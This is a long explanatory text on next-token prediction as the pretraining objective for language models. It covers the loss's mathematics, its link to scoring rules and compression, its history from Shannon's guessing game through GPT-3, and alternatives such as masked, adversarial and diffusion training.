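To see what this does, suppose the vocabulary after "I am" has only three tokens, and the model gives "very" 0.6, "not" 0.3 and "so" 0.1. The sentence continues with "so", which makes the gradient +0.6 for "very", +0.3 for "not" and −0.9 for "so". Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. If it moved the logits by exactly these amounts, the new probabilities would be 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. (In practice the steps are far smaller. The program also can't set the logits directly, so it works out how each of the network's internal numbers affects them and changes those.)

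This step lowers the probability of "not", although "I am not" is good English. That probability rises when the program reaches a passage where "not" follows "I am". Suppose "so" follows "I am" a fraction $q$ of the time, and the model gives it probability $p$. The average gradient on its logit is then $p - q$, so the upward and downward adjustments cancel when $p = q$. This may be partly why Goldberg was right not to worry much that imitation penalizes equally valid wordings. Each step does penalize them, but over many passages each wording can keep a probability that matches how often people use it.

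### From tokens to whole texts

Multiplying the six probabilities in the table gives the model's probability for the whole continuation:

$$0.25 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 \times 0.80 = 0.002$$

The model would therefore continue "I" in exactly this way once in 500 attempts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

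The left side is $-\log 0.002$, or 6.21, which is the sum of the losses in the table. Lowering the total token loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole text. This follows from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences, so a letter can be split into hundreds of next-token predictions without losing anything. If every next-token distribution were correct, the model would also give every complete letter its correct probability.

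A text's likelihood allows each word to depend on all the words before it, not only the last few. A pronoun on page three can depend on a name on page one, if the model can process that much text at once.

### What the average loss contains

Let $q$ be the distribution that the corpus comes from, meaning the probability of each possible text when people write texts of this kind. Let $p$ be the model's distribution. The average loss on texts drawn from $q$ is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

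$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p(x)]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log q(x)]}_{\text{entropy of } q} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence from } q \text{ to } p}$$

To derive this, write $-\log p(x)$ as $-\log q(x) + \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ and average over $q$.

The entropy measures how unpredictable human writing is even to a perfect predictor. Someone who has written "I remember how your mother" could continue in many ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so training can't reduce it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the corpus distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Because the entropy is fixed, lowering the cross-entropy always lowers the KL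 divergence.

Researchers can measure only the sum. They compute the model's average loss on human text that was not used in training, since the model could have memorised its training text. To separate the two parts they would need $q$, which nobody knows. Counting what people wrote next can estimate $q$ only after short passages, because most passages of more than a few dozen words occur only once.

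They can still estimate the entropy, for example by measuring how the loss falls as models grow and extrapolating. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) fitted curves to the losses of 77 public models and 98 small ones of their own on recent web text. The fits were consistent with an entropy anywhere from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte. (The sentence about sorrow had a loss of 0.24, below this range, but its probabilities are invented and a stock phrase is easier to predict than ordinary text.) The width of this range matters a good deal when a model's loss is already close to the entropy. If a model had a loss of 0.40, better training could remove between 0.07 and 0.14 of it.

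Comparing two models on the same text is easier because the unknown entropy is the same for both and cancels out. If one has a loss of 0.40 nats per byte and the other 0.42, the first is closer to the corpus distribution by about 0.02 nats per byte, apart from sampling error.

The entropy also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor may use. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English text and took his results to suggest that the uncertainty per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes that Shannon's data covered only modest lengths, and uses language models to find structure over longer distances. The paper also points out that developers now train these models essentially to succeed at Shannon's guessing game. However, a model's loss gives only an upper limit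 on the entropy, because the two are equal only for an ideal predictor, as *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) notes.

### Why the true frequencies score best

Statisticians developed ways to score probability forecasts long before large language models existed. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, her forecast can't be marked simply right or wrong, but a scoring rule can grade it. A scoring rule is a formula that turns her stated probabilities and the outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

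The logarithmic score is the log of the probability a forecaster assigned to the actual outcome, and it is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery trace it at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. The loss used in pretraining is this score with the sign reversed.

Suppose the next word after some phrase is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A model that gives A and B those probabilities has an expected log score of

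$$0.7 \log 0.7 + 0.3 \log 0.3 \approx -0.61$$

A more confident model, which gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, has an expected score of about −0.76. It gains a little when A comes up but loses much more when B does. The table compares the log score with two other ways of scoring the same forecasts. The Brier score is $2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$, where $i$ is the word that occurred. In the last column, the model guesses a word by sampling from its probabilities and gets one point if the guess is correct.

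| Model's probabilities for A and B | Expected log score | Expected Brier score | Expected points for a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.76 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1 and 0 | −∞ | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Both the log score and the Brier score are highest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Giving a point for each correct guess instead favors a model that always guesses A. The expected number of points is the probability given to the actual word, averaged over outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it is improper, because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the most likely outcome. A model trained this way would learn to give B no probability, even though nearly a third of writers use it.

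If the model were instead scored on how often its most probable word was correct, the last three rows would all score 0.70. This rule is proper because no prediction scores better than the true frequencies, but it isn't strictly proper because a grossly overconfident prediction can score just as well.

In the example, the true frequencies have an entropy of 0.61, which is the lowest possible average loss. The more confident model has a loss of 0.76, and the extra 0.15 is its KL divergence.

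A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For instance, tokens it gives a 70% probability should come next 70% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that training on likelihood naturally promotes calibration, and the evidence for base models is quite good. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities of 45 saved versions of public models after training, and the loss fell by less than 0.34% in every case, so the models had little miscalibration of this kind to correct.

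Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A program that ignores the text and gives each word its overall frequency in English is perfectly calibrated, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, but useless for writing a letter. It is like a weather forecast that gives Seattle's historical average every 4 July. The log score favours a model that uses the preceding text, because moving from overall frequencies to the correct frequencies for each context lowers the expected loss. For example, a model has to use the preceding words to predict "loss" after "I am so sorry for your". Calibration is also measured against what people write rather than what is true, so a calibrated model can give a false sentence a high probability if people often write it.

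The Brier score in the table also has its best value at the true frequencies, but *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason for using the logarithm instead. The log score requires only the probability of the text that a person wrote, whereas the Brier score also requires the sum of the squared probabilities of every text the person could have written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. Apart from trivial rescaling, the log score is the only proper rule that depends only on the probability of the observed outcome.

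Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by applying other scoring rules to one token at a time. The sum then covers only the vocabulary, and the best possible model still has the correct probabilities for whole texts. They report substantial improvements from replacing the log score with the Brier or spherical score (another strictly proper rule), including for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But they measured translation with BLEU and summarisation with ROUGE, and they changed the larger models' loss only during instruction tuning. Their results suggest that the log score isn't the only usable objective, but are limited evidence for replacing it in pretraining.

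All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best answer, so the choice between them matters only because real models can't reach it. The log score penalizes a model especially heavily for giving almost no probability to something a person wrote. The penalty is 6.9 nats for a probability of 0.001 and infinite for a probability of zero. A model trained with the log score therefore has to give some probability to unusual continuations, including clumsy ones if the corpus contains them.

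### Prediction and compression

The same loss is also the size of the file that the model could compress the text into. By Shannon's source coding theorem, no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source. Arithmetic coding comes very close to this limit if the probabilities are correct.

To compress the words after "I" in the earlier sentence, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. "Am" gets a quarter of the interval. The encoder keeps that quarter and divides it the same way, and "so" gets a tenth of that quarter. After six tokens, the remaining interval is 0.002 wide, which is the probability of the whole continuation. The encoder stores a binary number that identifies this interval. The decoder runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way, and recovers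 each token by finding which part contains the stored number.

A narrower interval takes more binary digits to identify. The ideal length is $-\log_2 0.002$, or about 9 bits, and arithmetic coding needs at most a couple more. The same words take 208 bits when stored at 8 bits per character. Dividing a loss in nats by 0.69 gives the length in bits, so training that lowers the loss shortens the file by the same proportion.

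In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file. The output was 8.9% of the original size, compared with 32.3% for the common compression program gzip, which had access to much longer stretches of the file. When gzip also had to work in blocks of 2,048 bytes, as Llama 2 did, its output was 48.1% of the original size. Some of Llama 2's advantage may come from having seen Wikipedia during training.

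Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained mainly on text, can also compress images and audio. It reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. Learning to predict text had evidently enabled the model to find patterns in other kinds of data when given a short stretch of it.

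These figures leave out the model, which the decoder also needs. Llama 2's parameters take up about 14 billion bytes. With them included, the compressed Wikipedia file is 1,408.9% of its original size. A model this big would save space only when compressing far more data.

Computing how many bits a model needs to compress a text requires little judgement. Two people who use the same model and text will get the same number unless one of them makes an arithmetic error. The number measures only how predictable the text is to the model, so a well-chosen sentence in a letter may take more bits than a cliché.

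### Likelihood in the terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL) terms, the text so far is a state, the next token is an action, and the corpus is a record of actions that people took. Training on likelihood teaches the model to imitate this record. One can also write this training as RL by inventing a suitable reward, though getting the same result takes some care.

In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, Pang and He (2020) start with a reward of 1 for completing a text that is in the data and 0 for any other text. A model that had to write its own text to get this reward would hardly ever succeed. Even the model in the earlier example, which predicts its sentence well, would reproduce it only once in 500 attempts, and the chance of reproducing a whole page is negligible. Pang and He therefore compute the update from the recorded texts instead of from text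 the model generates, which is called the offline setting in RL.

The update from Pang and He's reward is close to ordinary likelihood training, which adds up the gradients of $\log p$ for all the recorded tokens with equal weight. The difference is that Pang and He's version multiplies each token's gradient by the probability the model already gives that token. In the earlier sentence, "loss" would have a weight of 0.80 and "so" a weight of 0.10. The model therefore learns mostly from words it already finds likely.

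On a task of writing questions about a passage, this raised the BLEU score from 14.23 to 14.96, while perplexity on human-written questions rose from about 29 to 111. On news summaries, ROUGE-2 rose only from 17.10 to 17.16, while perplexity rose from about 20 to 133. The small gains in BLEU and ROUGE are weak evidence of quality, for the reasons already given. The rise in perplexity shows that a reward for reproducing recorded text is a different objective from likelihood. In the earlier example with the words A and B, if anything in the record earns a reward of 1, a model that always outputs A earns the full reward, as does one that always outputs B, whereas the log score is highest only when a model produces both words in the right proportions.

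Wu and colleagues found the reward that makes the two match exactly. They treat each token as a complete episode: the model samples one token, receives a reward, and stops. If the sampled token is the one in the corpus, the reward is 1 divided by the model's probability for it, and otherwise it is 0. In the usual RL notation, where $\pi$ is the model's policy, $s$ the text so far, $a$ the sampled token and $x$ the actual one,

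$$\nabla \log \pi(x \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[a = x]}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The left side is the direction in which likelihood training moves the model, and the right side is an RL update. For example, the model gave "so" a probability of 0.10. It would sample the word once in ten tries and receive a reward of 10 each time, so the word's average weight in the update is 1. With a reward of 1, as in Pang and He's version, the average weight would be only 0.1. Dividing the reward by the word's probability makes up for how rarely the model samples an unlikely word.

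The equation is exact, but it makes likelihood look more like ordinary RL than it is. The average reward for "so" is $0.10 \times 10 = 1$. If training raises its probability to 0.50, the reward falls to 2 and the average is still 1. This holds whenever the model gives the right token some probability, so training doesn't raise the average reward. Wu and colleagues have to hold the reward fixed while computing each update, then recalculate it. The reward is a convenient way to write the gradient and doesn't describe a goal anyone has for the text.

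It is useful for designing variations. For example, Wu and colleagues tried giving a small negative reward to wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most probable choices. They also changed how strongly the reward favours the actual token, which made the model's predictions more or less spread out. Perplexity still fell to similarly low values across these versions.

The main difference from RL is who produces the text. Pang and He make this clear by comparing two averages:

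$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}[\log p_{\text{model}}(y)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}[\log p_{\text{human}}(y)]$$

Training on likelihood raises the first. It needs texts by people and the model's probabilities for them, and developers have both. The second average rates the model's own writing by how likely a person would have been to write it. Nobody can compute that, because the probabilities of human writing are unknown, and a reward model or an automatic score would have to stand in for them. (Even with the right probabilities, it would measure how human-like a text is and not directly how good.)

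People write all the text used in pretraining, so the model gets no feedback on its own mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues wanted to remove this problem, called exposure bias. The model also gets no credit for an excellent sentence that nobody in the corpus wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers, so it can earn the highest reward for a solution that no person has found.

The other difference is that pretraining gets more feedback from each text. DeepSeek's answer key gave one result for a whole answer, so every token in a right answer received the same weight, whether it belonged to the key step or to a detour. In pretraining, the recorded next token is the right answer at each position, and the gradient adjusts the logits of the entire vocabulary there. Developers can reward single tokens in RL too, but they then need a way to score each token the model writes, whereas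 recorded text already contains the tokens needed for scoring.

The same log score formula can be used in pretraining and to reward a model for forecasts it produces. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a model forecasts probabilities and is rewarded once the outcome is known, using the log score or one of several other proper scoring rules. On questions held back from training, all the reward-trained versions had better Brier scores and calibration than the original model, and the version trained on the log score had the best calibration.

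## How next-word prediction became the first training step

### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951 no machine could predict English well, so Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, used a person. He picked a passage the person had never read and asked them to guess the first letter, then the second, and so on, counting the space as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, he told them the right letter. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable, where the text could continue in the most ways.

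In a second version the person kept guessing until each letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 letters, 79 took one guess and only 8 took more than five. The list of numbers holds the same information as the passage. If the guesser had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses in the same order, the twin could rebuild the text from the numbers alone. (Compressing text with a language model works in much the same way, with two copies of the model as the twins.)

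Shannon used these counts to put limits on the entropy of English, the part of the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess the other 20%. The uncertainty might be the same everywhere, with 80–20 odds at every letter, which comes to 0.72 bits per letter. Or it might be bunched up. If 60% of the letters are certain and the rest are coin flips between two candidates, the first guess is again right 80% of the time, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that take $i$ guesses, the general limits for an ideal guesser are

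$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

When the guesser knew the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the estimated entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. It would be 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely.

The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The samples came from one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, by Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, notes that Shannon used a single guesser. Still, Cover and King had people gamble on the next letter of the same text in 1978 and got an upper limit of 1.25 bits, according to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimate from modern language models converts to between 0.38 and 0.48 bits per byte, below Shannon's whole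 range. They used web text and models that could look back much further than 100 letters, so the two results needn't conflict.

### A component in other systems

Shannon's guesser already knew English. IBM's speech recognition group, which started in 1972, needed a machine with some of the same knowledge, because different strings of words can sound alike. Frederick Jelinek ran the group for many years. In his history of it, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he gives the rule its program followed. Given a sound $A$, the program searches for the words $W$ that make this product as large as possible:

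$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor is the probability that a person saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability of the words themselves. The group called the part that estimates this probability a language model. "I am sorry for your loss" and "I am sorry for you're loss" sound the same, so only the second factor can distinguish them.

At first the group worked with an artificial grammar that generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The group had chosen the grammar's probabilities, so it knew them, but it didn't know the probabilities for real office correspondence. A linguist on the team promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did, and the group settled on trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it by counting. If "for your" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "loss" follows it 20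 times, "loss" gets a probability of 0.02. In a trigram table, these observed frequencies are exactly the probabilities that make the training text most likely.

Raw counts give a probability of zero to any word combination missing from the training text, so the recogniser can never output it. The group therefore blended the frequencies of three-word sequences with those of two-word sequences and single words. Its members were sure that a model with proper grammar would do better, but adding parts of speech didn't help.

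The same group then applied the rule to translation. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) replaced the sound with a French sentence and searched for the English sentence it most likely came from. The translation part had to learn from pairs of matching French and English sentences, taken from the records of the Canadian parliament. The language model needed only English text, which existed in far larger amounts.

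Researchers tested how much a language model could do alone by shuffling the words in each of 38 short sentences and having a trigram model pick the most probable order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and another 8 with the same meaning. One failure was "In our missions research organization has two." Their full translation system used an even simpler model based on word pairs. Of its 73 test translations, the researchers judged 48% reasonable and 37% ungrammatical.

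By 1992, IBM's researchers were treating prediction as a contest in its own right. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) counted trigrams in 583 million words and measured the model's loss on a separate collection of about a million words. The loss was 1.75 bits per character, compared with 4.43 for a standard compression program. They admitted that the trigram idea "seems almost moronic" as linguistics because it captures only a word's immediate neighbourhood, and they challenged others to beat their result on the same text. Lower loss mattered in practice because it led directly to better speech recognition, translation and spelling correction.

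Trigram counts have another weakness, which more text only partly fixes. A model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should give "A dog was running in a room" a higher probability as a result, but the two sentences share no run of three words. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the table of counts with a neural network that represents each word as a vector of 30 to 100 numbers. The network computes the next word's probabilities from the vectors of the words before it, and training adjusts the vectors and the network together to raise the likelihood of the training text. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts, so they tend to get similar vectors, which lead to similar predictions. Training on one sentence can therefore raise the probability of many similar sentences.

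The network predicted the next word better than the best n-gram models on two collections of text. Unlike the IBM tables, it also produced a description of each word that other programs could use, and it learned these descriptions from unlabelled text.

### From component to preparation

Dai and Le (2015) went further and reused the whole network. According to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), Dai and Le first trained a network on plain text, either to predict the next word or to reproduce its input, and then trained it on labelled examples of a task. It did better than an identical network that started from random numbers.

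Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know what such a network learns before it sees any labels. They trained one to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes, which took a month on four graphics processors. Then they froze the network and trained a simple classifier that took its 4,096 internal units as input, using sentences from film reviews marked as positive or negative. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time, beating the previous record of 90.2% set by a combination of 30 models. With only a dozen or so labelled examples, it matched some systems trained on thousands.

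Nearly all of this ability came from one unit. Its value rose as the network read praise and fell as it read complaints. A simple cut-off on that value sorted a set of longer film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated reviews, most of the reviews were favourable or unfavourable to match. The network had not been trained to detect opinions, but an angry review continues differently from a happy one, so tracking the difference lowers the network's loss.

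The same experiments show how much the results depend on the training corpus. The network was trained only on product reviews, so it learned little about restaurants or the scenes described in captions. The classifier scored 95.22% on Yelp reviews of businesses, slightly below the 95.64% of a program that counts word sequences, and it did poorly on captions of pictures and videos.

Later developers trained models on a wider range of text. ULMFiT, which Howard and Ruder published in 2018, began with a language model trained on Wikipedia articles and adapted it to sort texts by topic or opinion. With 100 labelled examples, it could match a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many. The same year, OpenAI trained GPT, a network with 117 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 7,000 unpublished books. After further training on each of 12 tasks, GPT beat the previous best result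 on 9, including answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

These systems still needed labelled examples and a round of training for every task. OpenAI skipped that round with GPT-2 in 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the text of 8 million web pages. To get a summary, the researchers gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:", because that phrase usually comes before a summary on the web. The summaries were poor, with ROUGE scores barely above those of three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 did better at answering questions in conversations about a given passage, where it matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers.

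GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI tested it mostly by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Its parameters did not change during these tests. It predicted the text that would follow the examples, as if continuing a document. It added two-digit numbers correctly 76.9% of the time with no examples and 100% with several, and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time. Language models had once been components for choosing between similar-sounding phrases, but people could now give one a task in ordinary words.

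### What a single token can require

A program trained to continue text learned to add because adding helps it predict some tokens. For example, a document might contain this passage: "The undertaker charged £1,900, the flowers came to £240 and the hall was £85. The five children split the bill, so each of them owed £". The next token is 445 (taking the number as one token).

A trigram model predicts the next token from "owed £" alone. A model that has learned English grammar and something about prices might spread its probability evenly over the numbers from 100 to 999, which gives the right one a probability of 1/900 and a loss of 6.8 nats. A model that adds the three amounts, divides by five and puts 90% on the result has a loss of 0.1. No knowledge of style or syntax can close that gap for this token. In other passages, a model predicts better if it has learned the name of a capital city,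 or has kept track of which character in a detective story had the key. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the sentiment paper and later OpenAI's chief scientist, made the strong claim in an interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality".

Next-word prediction rewards learning to calculate, but only weakly. If one token in 100,000 needs a calculation like this one, learning to do it lowers the average loss by less than 0.0001 nats, while learning spelling and common phrases lowers it in every sentence. A network with limited capacity will learn the frequent patterns first. This is consistent with systems having mastered grammar long before arithmetic, though it doesn't prove that frequency is the reason.

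A low loss does not require human-like understanding in every respect. When Shlegeris and colleagues tested people against language models at next-token prediction in 2022, the people lost even to quite small versions of GPT-3, which could not do most of what an educated adult does. Mahoney had held, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, that predicting text as well as a person does is "equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem". But writing a letter draws on abilities that next-token prediction hardly tests, and a model can gain an advantage from thousands of tiny regularities in wording that no person would bother to learn.

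### Masked words

Filling in blanks was another candidate for the first training step. Google's researchers hid 15% of the tokens in a text and trained BERT, the network behind BERTScore, to predict them from the words on both sides. In "I am so ___ for your loss", the words after the gap help at least as much as those before it. Using the words on both sides is an advantage for sorting or comparing finished texts, and soon after its release in 2018 BERT overtook the first GPT on such tasks.

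BERT's training on hidden tokens has two drawbacks as preparation for writing. It scores predictions for only the hidden 15% of tokens, whereas next-token training scores them for nearly every token. The predictions also don't multiply into a probability for a whole text, because each one relies on later words that a writer would not have written yet. A next-token model can write text by doing what it did in training, but BERT has no equally natural way to start.

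### A second network as judge

A more ambitious alternative was to train a network to do the scoring. In adversarial training, one network generates text and another, the distinguisher, learns to distinguish it from human text. The generator receives a reward whenever the distinguisher classifies its text as human. This seems to get around the lack of an automatic score, because the distinguisher only has to detect text that isn't human, and nobody has to define good writing.

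Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page from a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment and other subjects, compares this method with scoring by log probability. Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles put to them and the model can't. A distinguisher can check the grid and catch the failure. With log probability, the model merely gives the correct grid a low probability, and it is hard to tell whether the model is bad or people are unpredictable. (That is the problem of the unknown entropy again.)

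Arbital also raises a theoretical concern about log probability, that text can be easy to imitate but hard to predict. Take the line "8,633 is 89 × 97". An imitator can choose the two factors first, multiply them, and write the line down. A model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest. No known method could factor such numbers in a reasonable time if they were hundreds of digits long, even though anyone with a computer could produce the lines.

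A distinguisher can only penalize differences it can detect. In Arbital's example, a model produces pictures of cats with hidden messages in them, and the distinguisher accepts the pictures as human work. Log probability avoids this problem because it scores the model on what people produced, not on the model's own output.

For text, practical problems mattered more than any of these. An image generator can learn from how the distinguisher's score changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. SeqGAN, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2016, therefore used reinforcement learning, with the distinguisher's score as the reward. To score an unfinished sentence, it completed the sentence several times and averaged the scores. Even SeqGAN began by training its generator to predict the next word, using the ordinary likelihood objective.

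Several groups reported that generative adversarial networks (GANs) wrote better sentences than models trained on likelihood alone. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed that the comparison was unfair because it measured the quality of single sentences and ignored variety. A system can score well on quality by writing a few safe sentences over and over. Lowering a likelihood model's temperature, a setting that divides the logits before they become probabilities, also trades variety for quality. A temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "very", "not" and "so" to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

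Caccia and colleagues ran the likelihood models at many temperatures and compared them with the adversarial ones on quality and variety together. The likelihood models did better across the whole range, took less computation to train, and were easier to train. The result applies to the small networks and short texts of that time, so it doesn't rule out a better adversarial method. But exposure bias, the main argument for abandoning likelihood training, turned out to matter less than many researchers had believed.

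### A loss that developers could forecast

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave developers a commercial reason to keep using this loss. They trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss on new text fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computing power. Doubling the parameters, with enough data, lowered the loss by about 5%. A developer could train a series of small models, draw the curve, and estimate the loss of a far more expensive one.

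Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between size and data. They fitted the loss in nats per token with a formula, in which $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term estimates the entropy of the text. The second is the loss added by the network's limited size, $N$, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text, $D$. The computation needed for training grows roughly with $N$ times $D$, so the formula can be used to compare two ways of using about the same amount of computation. Gopher was DeepMind's largest language model until then, and DeepMind built Chinchilla to test the prediction.

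| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's larger size lowered its loss by 0.03 nats relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training text raised it by 0.09. Chinchilla's total loss was only about 0.06 nats lower, yet it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. After Chinchilla, developers used much more of it to train on more data.

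The formula's constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a chart in the paper, fitted the formula again, and got 1.82 for the first term. That shift of 0.13 is more than twice the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so the formula doesn't reliably estimate the true entropy of text. It is more useful for forecasting a model's loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The curves don't predict what a model with that loss will be able to do, which was harder to forecast.

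### Recent practice

Developers have kept next-token prediction as the first training objective while scaling up nearly everything else in training. In *RLP* (2025), Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, describe it as the dominant way to begin training. They propose using reinforcement learning in the last phase of pretraining, but they too start with models already trained to predict tokens.

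DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as Chinchilla. Its developers added a second loss, with less weight, for predicting the token after the next one. Training a model on far more text than is optimal for its size under Hoffmann's formula costs more than reaching the same loss with a larger model and less text. But the smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with millions of users may save more on running it than the extra training cost.

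Diffusion language models depart further from the recipe, because they don't write from left to right. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, learns by filling in blanks, as BERT did. In training, a program hides a random fraction of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden ones from the rest. To write, the model starts with a text that is all blanks and fills them in over several rounds. It doesn't have BERT's difficulty with getting started, because its training included texts with every token hidden.

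The loss in this training is still tied to likelihood. A model can fill in a sentence in many orders, and each order gives a product of probabilities. Suppose there are only two orders, with products of 0.002 and 0.008. If the model chooses between them at random, it writes the sentence with a probability of 0.005, and the exact loss is 5.30 nats. Training instead averages the losses of the two orders, 6.21 and 4.83, which gives 5.52. This average can never be lower than the exact loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the exact loss. LLaDA's developers reported results close to those of a next-token model of similar size. For LLaDA2.0, which has 100 billion parameters, the developers converted a model already trained on next-token prediction.

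## Where likely text and good text differ

Developers train both next-token networks and diffusion language models to assign high probability to text that people have written. Anyone who expects such a model to write good letters also assumes that a model that assigns high probability to its corpus will write like the people in it, and that those people write well. Both assumptions hold often enough to make base models useful, but both also fail in several ways that need different remedies.

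### A good likelihood and bad samples

Suppose $p$ is an excellent language model and $q$ is a program that prints random tokens. Someone combines them into one model that uses $p$ for one document in 100 and $q$ for the rest. Almost everything it writes is gibberish, yet its likelihood is nearly as good as that of $p$. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give the reason in one line:

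$$-\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\le\; -\log p(x) + \log 100$$

The combined model gives every text at least a hundredth of the probability that $p$ gives it. The extra loss for a whole document is therefore at most log 100, about 4.6 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token. The predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was 13 times as large.

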